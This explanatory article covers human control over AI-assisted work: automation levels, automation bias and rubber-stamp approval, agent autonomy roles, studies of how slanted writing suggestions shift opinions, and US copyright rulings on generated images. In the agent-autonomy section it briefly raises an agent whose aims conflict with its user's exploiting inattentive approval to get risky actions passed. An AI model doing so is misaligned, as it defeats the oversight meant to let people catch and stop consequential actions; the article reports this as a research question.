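# Human Authorship and Approval in AI-Assisted Work: Options, Drafts and Unreviewed Output

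## The roles an AI tool can take, and where a person decides

AI-assisted work is any text, image, program or proof that a person makes with the help of an artificial intelligence system. Most of these systems are generative, meaning they turn a request in ordinary language into new material, such as a phrase, a picture or a thousand lines of code. People decide much more of the result in some cases than in others. Some writers accept a single suggested word, while some websites publish pages that nobody on their staff has opened. The label "made with AI" fits both cases, so readers learn little from it about who chose the contents, whether anyone checked them, or who is responsible for mistakes.

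An AI tool can take three roles in a piece of work. In the option role, the AI offers several possibilities or short suggestions, and a person composes the work and decides what goes into it. In the drafting role, the AI produces a complete or nearly complete draft, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. In unreviewed generation, the AI's output reaches readers or goes into use before a person has checked it.

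### One appeal letter, made in three ways

Suppose a charity that runs a night shelter writes to its donors every winter.

In the option role, the charity's fundraiser asks a chatbot for ten opening sentences, dislikes eight of them, joins half of one to half of another and writes the rest of the letter alone. The fundraiser starts the work, chooses what goes in and can stop the letter simply by not writing it. The fundraiser is also as responsible for this letter as for any other.

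In the drafting role, the AI writes the whole letter at the fundraiser's request, including the opening, a story about a guest, the number of people sheltered last winter and the request for money. The AI makes nearly all the small choices, and the draft then goes to the director, who makes the large choice of whether to send it, change it or refuse it. Either of them can stop the letter. A director who approves the letter answers for it, although nothing in the finished letter shows whether the director read it closely or at all.

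In unreviewed generation, the system writes a different letter to every donor on the charity's list each November and sends the files to a mailing firm. Someone switched it on, perhaps years ago, but the system chooses the words. Anyone who knows the schedule could stop it, but nobody has a reason to until a donor calls. The charity is still accountable to that donor because its name is on the letterhead, but it is hard to say who inside the charity is responsible.

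The letter might say that the shelter took in 4,000 people last winter when the true figure is 400. In the first version, the fundraiser wrote that number. In the second, the AI wrote it and the director had a chance to catch it. In the third, a donor is the first person to read it.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers classified machines this way long before software wrote letters. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not yet feasible, so Sheridan and Verplank described intermediate arrangements that would bring some of the benefit. Their ten levels of automation usually appear in a condensed form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column below applies each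 level to the charity's letter.

| Level | Who does what | The appeal letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The fundraiser writes and posts it |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options | A list of every template the charity owns |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options to a few | Ten suggested openings |
| 4 | The computer proposes one option | One full draft, which the director must post |
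| 5 | The computer carries out its proposal if the person approves | One full draft, which the director's click sends |
| 6 | The computer acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | The draft goes out at five o'clock unless someone cancels it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports | The director receives a copy afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked | Copies sit in a folder |
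| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to report | The director hears only of letters that the system flags |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone | Nobody at the charity hears anything |

The option role sits at levels 2 and 3, and the drafting role at 4 and 5. The biggest change comes between 5 and 6. If the director is on holiday, a level 5 letter waits for approval, but a level 6 letter goes out anyway. Whether a level 6 letter counts as reviewed depends on whether anyone opened it before five o'clock. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces part of the original 1978 table, in which the computer at level 6 informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action. The later, condensed version allows only a restricted time.

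From level 7 upward, the person can no longer prevent anything, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out, which can matter a good deal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. The plane's manual did not describe MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, and the pilots had no training in how to override it.

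People came to rely on the list more than Sheridan and his colleagues intended. Its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and in 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". A letter involves dozens of such steps, so the fundraiser might work at level 3 for the opening sentence while a database picks the recipients at level 10.

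Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels can be ranked in order. If a machine filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what exists, the machine has much of the power over the outcome, even though offering options seems a lesser role than choosing among them. The ten openings are a small example. If all ten begin with a man asleep in the snow, the letter probably will too, even though the fundraiser chose freely among them.

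Shneiderman objects to placing human control and automation on a single line, because that implies more automation always means less human control. He proposes two separate axes instead. A modern camera scores high on both because it sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph.

### Why the person at the end may not catch the error

Levels 4 and 5 rely on a person to notice the machine's mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is hard to do well. The paper covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

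Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators do both of these badly. Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and is likely to have to take over when something unusual has already gone wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

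Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

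Only some of this applies to a letter. A draft can wait, so the director has time that a plant operator lacks and can look up last winter's figures. The points about skill and attention apply better. A director who has not written an appeal for three years is probably a worse judge of one, and the fiftieth clean draft is likely to be read less closely than the first. Checking also takes effort that can cancel the gain. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

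Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow the machine against evidence within reach. For example, the director approves "4,000 people" even though the annual report on the same desk gives the figure as 400. It also causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a donor who died in the spring and is still on the list. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never respond that way and would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

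*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found complacency, or failure to keep monitoring a machine, in experts as well as novices. Complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most offices, and simple practice did not cure it. In one study of pilots, having a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce the related problem of automation bias. In another study, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce it. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that it matters who is named as the approver.

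Approval is nominal when the person approving has not done the checking that approval is supposed to represent. Nominal approval looks the same as real approval from outside, so researchers plant errors in drafts, or find existing ones, and measure the miss rate, which is the share of errors that remain after human review. They have done this with clinicians who approve AI-written replies to patients.

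### Five roles for the user

The newer scales address AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by browsing the web, running code and writing files. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each of their five levels after what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so autonomy is a design choice separate from the agent's ability. To show this, they keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

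| The user's role | What happens to the request | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code along the way | The planning, and a say before any action |
| 2. Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide it: the agent reads reports, the user analyses data | Power to take over the agent's work and hand it back; a shared view of progress |
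| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking which literature to pursue and whether its sources are sound | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent picks the sources, data and format, and turns to the user only for passwords, obstacles it cannot clear and consequential steps | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
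| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with figures | An emergency off-switch |

The difference between a user who acts as a consultant and one who acts as an approver is easiest to see in how the agent chooses the report's format. The agent may ask a consultant what the report most needs to do. With an approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks for confirmation, offering alternatives only if the user says no. The user makes the final decision in both roles, but shapes the report only as a consultant.

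A fundraiser who asks for ten openings is an operator. If nobody at the charity reads the mailing before it goes out, the charity is an observer. The full draft is harder to classify, because a director who accepts it with a click is an approver, while one who rewrites two paragraphs is using a freedom that Feng and colleagues give to collaborators. The drafting role covers both, and which one a director becomes may depend on how busy they are.

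Feng and colleagues raise questions about each level that they do not answer, and those about the approver level are the most awkward. They ask how a designer can keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and how an agent can know which actions are consequential if the user has not listed them. An agent whose aims conflict with its user's might also exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. They recommend the approver level for work made up of many low-stakes decisions, and the operator level where the stakes and the expertise are high. Much professional drafting is high-stakes work, yet the person's role in it is that of approver.

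### In the loop, at the gate, on the record

Organisations that want to reassure people about AI often promise a human in the loop, meaning that a process needs a human decision to continue. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who can intervene while the agent acts. Level 5 of the 1978 list has a human in the loop, and level 6 has a human on the loop.

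Liu and colleagues adopt the five user roles and sort them into risk tiers: operator and collaborator are low, consultant and approver are medium, and observer is high. They place any observer-level agent in the top tier, whatever its other scores. This is a reasonable first sort, but the role alone cannot distinguish a director who reads every draft from one who clicks through them without reading.

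An approval stage is a point in a production process where a person or a checking program must pass output before it goes further. A program that blocks any letter whose figures differ from the charity's accounts is an approval stage, and it would catch the error in the example better than a tired director would. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the approver may even be another AI system, since the "user" is whoever issued the request. A whole AI system can also be designed around approval stages, as in Eric Drexler's open agency model, where AI components make proposals and people decide on them.

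Sign-off is a narrower term for a named person's formal statement that they have checked a work and take responsibility for it. The director's click is a decision in the loop and gets the letter through an approval stage, but it counts as sign-off only when the director's name appears under a statement that they have checked the letter. A program can run a check, but it cannot give sign-off because it cannot be held to account afterwards.

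### Why one scale is not enough

All the scales so far run from more human to more machine. Suppose the shelter sends two more letters. The AI writes every word of the first from a two-line request, then the director compares each figure with the accounts and a colleague in finance independently checks them again. The fundraiser writes the second, lets a completion tool finish the sentence about last winter's numbers, and posts it without rereading. The second letter is more human by any measure of who did the writing, but it is also more likely to mislead its readers because nobody checked what the tool added.

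Journals and universities increasingly require disclosure, a statement to readers or users that AI took part in making a work. The statement "AI was used", though often true, is nearly useless. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026), by a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, instead grades six properties, or facets, separately. An author can apply them to a whole document or to a single paragraph.

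| Facet | What it records | Grades, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Form, F0–F4 | Changes to an existing version | None; spelling; grammar; local style; reorganisation of the whole |
| Generation, G0–G5 | How the text came about | By hand; completed phrases; simple prompt; detailed prompt; long conversation; multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation, E0–E4 | Who checked it | Nobody; software only; a person, in part; a person, in full; several stages or independent checkers |
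| Intent, I0–I4 | What the AI was for | Nothing stated; correcting language; reworking existing text; new text; ideas and argument |
| Control, C0–C4 | Who directed the work | A person entirely; AI within narrow limits; a person guiding the AI; mostly AI, with a person selecting or approving; a largely automatic pipeline |
| Traceability, T0–T4 | Whether anyone can reconstruct the process | No record; informal notes; prompts or excerpts; full logs and drafts; independently verifiable records |

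Form, Generation and Evaluation are the core for everyday use. The other three are extensions, because each extra grade takes effort and gives authors another chance to be inconsistent.

The machine-written letter is roughly G2 (a simple prompt), C3 (mostly AI with human approval) and E4 (independent checking). The fundraiser's letter is G1, C1 and E0. Someone who saw only the Control grades would wrongly trust the fundraiser's letter more, because those grades don't show that only the machine-written letter was independently checked.

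The facets also miss some differences in how people review and choose. Grade C3 covers "human selection or approval", so choosing the best of ten complete letters scores the same as accepting the only one, although the first person had something to compare. The Evaluation grades record how much of a text somebody reviewed and in how many stages, but not how attentively, so an inattentive full reading still earns an E3. Traceability helps a little because it depends on a production record, which is the stored drafts, prompts and edits that show who or what contributed each part of a work. A record can show that the director had the draft open for nine seconds. Without one, the other grades depend on what the author reports.

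Xexéo applied the scheme to the article that proposes it, which an AI system had largely drafted over a long conversation. The results show how unreliable self-grading can be. The worked example grades the article T3 for traceability, but an earlier passage grades it T2. Xexéo also grades it E3, which by the article's own definition requires a person to have reviewed the entire text, but the justification describes only a review of the conceptual structure and main claims. Xexéo calls for tests of whether different people would grade the same writing process alike, but the article reports none.

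## Suggestions offered while a person writes

The clearest example of the option role is a text editor that suggests how to continue a sentence. Email programs and word processors do this, and code editors have a similar feature. The writer can accept, change or ignore each suggestion, and so seems to remain in control of what the text contains. Researchers have tested this by recording people as they write, and by slanting the suggestions to see whether the writing shifts too.

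### From request to accepted sentence

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 1,445 writing sessions in enough detail to replay each keystroke. The suggestions came from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is now far out of date, but newer tools follow much the same steps. The writer begins below a short prompt and types freely. Pressing Tab brings up five continuations in a box under the cursor. The writer can move through them with the arrow keys and press Enter to accept one, which the editor adds to the end of the text. Pressing Escape or continuing to type dismisses all five. The writer can rewrite or delete accepted words later.

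The 63 writers, all hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, produced 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays. Sessions averaged 418 words and about 12 requests for suggestions. Writers accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the time but typed 72.6% of the final text themselves. The acceptance rate probably overstates how willing people are to accept suggestions, because these writers had been told to collaborate with the system and had asked for the suggestions. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) tested an editor that offered an unrequested continuation whenever the writer paused for about a second. On average, people accepted 12% of the suggestions when writing a letter of thanks and 18% when writing privately about what they were grateful for.

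Individual writers used the same tool very differently. Lee and colleagues measured how evenly each person and the model shared the turns. If a writer typed *H* separate stretches of text and accepted *M* suggestions, the score is

1 − |*H* − *M*| / (*H* + *M*).

Someone who typed 15 stretches of text and accepted 5 suggestions scores 0.5, and someone with equal numbers of each scores 1. One writer averaged about 0.45 and another stayed below 0.1. Scores varied much less between writing prompts than between writers.

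Counts of words and turns are a poor measure of a model's influence on ideas. In one of the stories, a shapeshifter called Jim loves a woman called Karen. The writer accepted a sentence from GPT-3 that mentioned Karen's asthma specialist, Dr. John, and then built the plot around him: Jim takes a job at the medical centre, shadows Dr. John and prepares to take over his patients when he goes on holiday. In a word count, GPT-3's contribution here is one sentence. New names of this kind appeared in 13% of the suggestions that story writers accepted, and the writers used 20% of those names again later. The model's influence on ideas is probably larger than these figures indicate, since most ideas don't include a new name.

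### Whose text it feels like

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not it legally is. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured it in 176 people, who each wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", which the editor presented as a writing coach. In both assisted tasks, the writer clicked a button to see a single sentence from GPT-4o in grey, and could press Tab to accept it up to the next punctuation mark.

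About 31% of the words in the proposals and 28% of those in the cover letters came from the AI. On a seven-point scale, writers' sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. They also found the assisted tasks about 0.9 points easier. Two trained raters and GPT-4o judged the quality of the texts. The proposals scored slightly lower than the emails, by 0.28 points out of seven, while the cover letters did not differ reliably from the emails.

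These comparisons are weaker than they look, because each kind of help was tested on a different kind of text. People may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email, with or without AI, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Another part of the experiment avoids this problem. Half the participants, chosen at random, supplied a sample of their earlier writing, and the system adapted its suggestions to their style. This group incorporated about five percentage points more AI text than the others, but their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher. A tool can therefore write more of a text while its user feels more like the author, so that feeling is poor evidence of who wrote what.

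In the CoAuthor sessions, writers who had typed a larger share of the text tended to feel more ownership, but the correlation was only 0.3. The amount of editing was hardly related to ownership.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, tested whether having a choice makes a difference. In their first study, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI text for another, picked one of three AI texts for another, and received a single AI text they could not alter for the last. Choosing among three texts gave people no more sense of control than receiving one. Editing did give them more, but the three AI methods did not differ reliably in whom people thought the text should belong to.

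The study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a small difference. The choice was also limited, since participants could not combine the three postcards or ask for others. Still, choosing among finished texts seems to give people less control than being free to change one.

The website had a blank field for the author's name. For each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI there, although most judged that the text belonged more to the AI than to them. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect, in which people sign text that they do not feel they wrote. Some participants regarded the AI as just a tool. Another worried that recipients "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". Seventeen of the 30 thought that nobody should have to label AI-assisted text.

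The second study repeated the test with 96 people and added a fictitious human ghostwriter called Sasha. Participants received one postcard attributed to an AI and another attributed to Sasha, although GPT-3 had written both. The effect appeared again, and the gap between felt and declared authorship was wider for Sasha than for the AI. So people who sign texts they did not write are following an old habit, and AI gives them many more occasions for it. A postcard is an easy case, because no employer or journal has rules about who may sign one.

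### How much credit a suggestion deserves

Most users leave the AI out of the byline. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company how much credit a writing partner should receive. Each participant imagined writing a document at work with either an AI system or a colleague, with about half assigned to each, and rated how much authorship credit the partner should receive for various contributions. A rating of −3 made the participant the sole author, −2 gave the partner an acknowledgement, −1 made the partner a secondary author and 0 meant equal authorship.

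| What the partner did | Credit if an AI | Credit if a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Wrote a few sentences | −1.74 | −1.38 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |

The AI received less credit than a colleague for almost every contribution, though the difference was not statistically significant for new ideas. Participants also gave more credit for content than for form. By their standards, a partner who supplies an idea would be a secondary author, and one who writes a few sentences would only be acknowledged. GPT-3 would therefore deserve more credit for the idea of Dr. John than for writing the sentence that introduced him.

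The survey described what the partner had contributed and asked participants to assume all of it reached the final text. Someone writing with a suggestion tool has no such summary. If writers often fail to notice where an idea came from, even an honest writer may give the tool too little credit.

### When the suggestions lean one way

Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with that side. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

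In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment and interviewed 19 other people who had just written with a similar assistant. During each interview, they replayed the session on screen, paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking.

The timing of the suggestions mattered a good deal because they appeared after a pause of a second or two, when a writer is usually working out what to say next. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Most people then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than searching their own memory for a point. Many accepted anything that did not contradict them, and some took the fluent prose as a sign of expertise. They might add a personal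 detail afterwards, but the suggestion had already set the topic.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting problems such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because they "weren't wrong". Each decision was reasonable, but the essay ended up arguing something its author had not intended. The participants still felt fully in control because they knew they could delete anything. Being able to delete suggestions protected them only against statements they disagreed with, because a writer has no reason to object to a true statement that displaces another true one.

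In the larger set of sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even when Bhat and colleagues excluded text that came directly from the AI. The suggestions may not have caused all of this difference, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has typed, so a person already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between assistants with opposite slants is better evidence of influence, because the researchers chose each assistant's slant.

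The latest replication is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. As before, the attitudes participants reported after writing moved towards the assistant's position. The topics were weightier this time and included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

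Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that slanted suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased views themselves, since writing a view can change what a person believes. Telling participants about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the shift. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this was a surprise, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation.

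These experiments show that being free to refuse a suggestion does little to protect writers from its influence. The assistants all had a deliberate slant, however, so the experiments do not measure how much an ordinary email program influences its users.

### Many writers, one assistant

A slight influence on one writer can become a visible pattern when thousands of people use the same model. Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some story writers no AI ideas, others one idea, and others up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, which gave each writer a reason to accept the help, but those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

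In the cover letters in *Who Owns the Text?*, the assistant kept producing stock phrases, such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", when it had no sample of the applicant's own style. An applicant, who doesn't see the other applicants' letters, may find such a sentence perfectly good, but an employer who reads fifty like it in a morning will probably disagree.

Lee and colleagues found a result that seems to show the opposite. They counted the different two-word combinations in a text relative to its length. Sentences that a person and GPT-3 had written together scored 0.923, compared with 0.884 for sentences by people alone and 0.876 for sentences by GPT-3 alone. But this measures the variety of wording within sentences, so a hundred cover letters could each score highly and still make the same three points.

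### Writers who want more help, or help of another kind

Many people who use suggestions like them and would like more. One CoAuthor participant needed a name for a stereotypical rich athlete and was delighted when GPT-3 offered "Chadwick". In the gratitude study, 35% of those who left comments said that the AI had helped them with ideas. Some of that help doesn't appear in acceptance figures. One participant wrote, "I didn't take the suggested text, but it spurred my thought process." The participant clearly thought of this as inspiration, though one could also call it influence.

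Bui and colleagues randomly assigned 401 people to one of two kinds of help. One group had the automatic continuations. The other had an assistant that asked questions in a side panel, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby, but wrote nothing in the document. Its questions appeared on request or after 20 seconds without typing.

People found the continuations easier to use than the questions, and those who had the continuations showed a larger rise in positive feelings after writing. People who had the questions claimed a larger share of ownership when they used a slider to divide it between themselves and the AI, but a separate questionnaire about ownership showed no difference. Those who had the questions were also more likely to say that the assistant had made them think more deeply (12% against 2%). Among people who had the continuations, those who accepted more of them felt less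 ownership (correlation −0.43). Accepting text may weaken the feeling of ownership, or people who care less about a letter may accept more. Every group had some form of AI, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of suggestion was better than no AI.

Writers also differ in which parts of the work they want to control. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*. They found that writers who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to keep control of planning what to say, while those who care most about form, such as creative writers, wanted to keep control of wording and revision. A novelist might therefore welcome a plot idea but resent a finished sentence, and a scientist might prefer help with wording to help with ideas.

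Sentence suggestions suit the scientist less well than this implies. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* suggest that someone who accepts a suggested sentence for its phrasing may also take on its idea. A tool could keep phrasing and ideas separate by rewording only what the writer has already said, or by offering ideas as notes too rough to paste into a paper.

Several design choices seem to help writers keep control of their text. Zhang and colleagues recommend offering suggestions only on request, keeping them to about a sentence and having the writer accept them piece by piece. Their experiment cannot confirm this advice, because every assisted text in it used the same short suggestions. Other research offers some support. Reza and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer completions left writers less satisfied, although paragraph-length suggestions improved the quality of the text.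 He and colleagues cite studies in which people felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, or when the AI's contributions appeared in a sidebar instead of in the text.

None of these designs leaves a trace in the finished document. In *Who Owns the Text?*, a suggestion was grey until the writer accepted it, then turned black like the rest of the text. The editor kept a log, but a reader of the cover letter would never see it. Zhang and colleagues propose that future editors mark AI passages permanently and display a running percentage of AI text. This would help with disclosure and remind writers which sentences to check again. It would still miss an idea like Dr. John once the writer had started typing his name.

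## Choosing among generated images: authorship in United States copyright law

A writing assistant adds a few words to a text that a person is composing, while an image generator such as Midjourney returns whole pictures, often four at a time. The user picks one, asks for variations on it, or changes the request and tries again, and can do this hundreds of times without drawing anything. Because each picture could serve as the finished work, the user may do nothing but describe and choose.

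In the United States, copyright begins with an author, so it matters whether choosing among generated images counts as authorship. If a picture has no author, anyone may copy it and sell the copies. Copyright arises automatically when an author makes a work, but American owners generally have to apply for registration before they can sue. The U.S. Copyright Office, which handles about half a million applications a year, has therefore faced most of these questions before the courts.

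### What the Office counts as authorship

The U.S. Copyright Office invited public comments in 2023, received more than 10,000, and published its conclusions in January 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*. The report applies an old distinction between ideas and expression. A person who draws a cat reading a newspaper owns the copyright in that drawing, but nobody can own the idea. In a 1989 case about a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

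Courts had already applied this test to people who give instructions to others. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. A man who gave a printer maps and detailed directions for combining them was the author of the result, because the printer only followed the directions. A person can therefore be the author of a work that someone else produces, provided that the other person makes no creative choices.

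The Copyright Office tested whether a prompt works like the directions to the printer by asking Google's Gemini for a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe", with some thirty more words about fog, lighting and focus. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt left out, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and put a human hand on the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology then generally available.

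The Office treats a person's own material differently if it remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing from the head and gave the drawing to an image generator with a prompt. The resulting picture, *Rose Enigma*, looked three-dimensional and realistic but kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems. The Office registered those elements but not the realistic shading or the lighting. It refused another applicant, who had used an AI tool to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph, because the photograph was not clearly recognisable in the result.

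People can also become authors by changing or arranging what a generator produces. Midjourney lets users mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part, which can turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. The Copyright Office accepts that such tools can let a user control where individual elements go, and decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough. Arranging many AI images can also qualify as authorship, although two or three elements are generally too few.

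Under these rules, choosing one picture out of four gives a person no copyright, because they have only approved something. Choosing fifty and placing them on the pages of a book can give them some, because that creates a new arrangement. Approval does have legal weight elsewhere. For instance, the EU's labelling rule exempts some AI-generated text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

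### Four claims to authorship

The first dispute over generated pictures of this kind concerned *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kashtanova. The Office registered it, then discovered that Midjourney had generated the images through trial and error, which Kashtanova said took "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and words on each page, but not the Midjourney images. Reprinting the comic without permission would infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but copying a single unedited picture probably would not. The Office still stands by this outcome, and its lawyers used it as an example in court in January 2026.

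Jason Allen won first place at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney, as Mondaq recounts. He applied to register it in September 2022 as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news and an examiner asked how he had made the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office refused registration. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends the refusal and sets out Allen's answer to the examiner. He entered prompts at least 624 times and received a grid of four images each time. He chose one image, asked for four variations on it, and selected the version he found acceptable. He then enlarged it and corrected flaws in Photoshop.

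Allen would not show the Office his prompts because he thought revealing them would be like "explaining a magic trick". He described only what they covered, such as the subject, tone, colours, composition and style. The examiner offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made, which would have taken only a few words on the form. Allen refused because he claimed the whole picture, and the Office turned him down three times between December 2022 and September 2023. According to a chronology by the law firm McBrayer, he sued in September 2024 and asked the court in August 2025 to decide in his favour without a trial. The Office asked for the same in its own favour in January 2026. Law360's page on the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, lists that filing as the latest development and shows no ruling.

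A ruling may not settle how much control a prompt can ever give. The Office argues that the judge should ask only whether its refusal was arbitrary or contrary to law, and should defer to its findings of fact. If the judge agrees, the Office could win without the court deciding that question. If Allen wins, the Office says, the court should send his application back to it for reconsideration.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* has ended, but it concerns a simpler claim. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. His application stated that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. An appeals court agreed on 18 March 2025 (The Fashion Law, *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI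 Works*). The appeals judges pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports. The denial leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse it. The appeals court ruled that a machine cannot be an author, but it did not decide whether a person who prompts the machine and selects from its output can be one, because Thaler had disclaimed any such role.

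*A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows how a picture made of AI-generated material can qualify for copyright registration. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the image-software company Invoke, began with a generated image, then repeatedly marked regions of it, generated new content for them and chose which results to keep. The Copyright Office first refused the application, but registered the picture at the end of January 2025 after Invoke supplied a time-lapse recording of the work. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. It creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, which an opponent could challenge in court.

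Keirsey and Allen both chose repeatedly among machine-generated material. Keirsey's choices determined what went where within one picture, and he could prove it. Allen mostly chose between whole pictures and kept his prompts secret, so the Copyright Office had little evidence of what he had controlled.

### The case for iteration

Many artists think the Copyright Office misunderstands how they work. One publishers' association compared a user who keeps revising prompts with a painter who dabs at a canvas until it matches the picture in the painter's mind. The painter's early mistakes don't prevent copyright in the finished painting.

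The Copyright Office's first reply to the artists is that effort does not count. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work alone, or "sweat of the brow", could earn copyright in a telephone directory. This is sound law, but it misses the artists' better point, that they are steering the picture. The Office's second reply addresses that point. A painter's next dab changes the existing canvas, but a revised prompt, in the Office's view, only "re-rolls" the dice and yields a new set of pictures to choose from. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, made a similar comparison with a roulette wheel.

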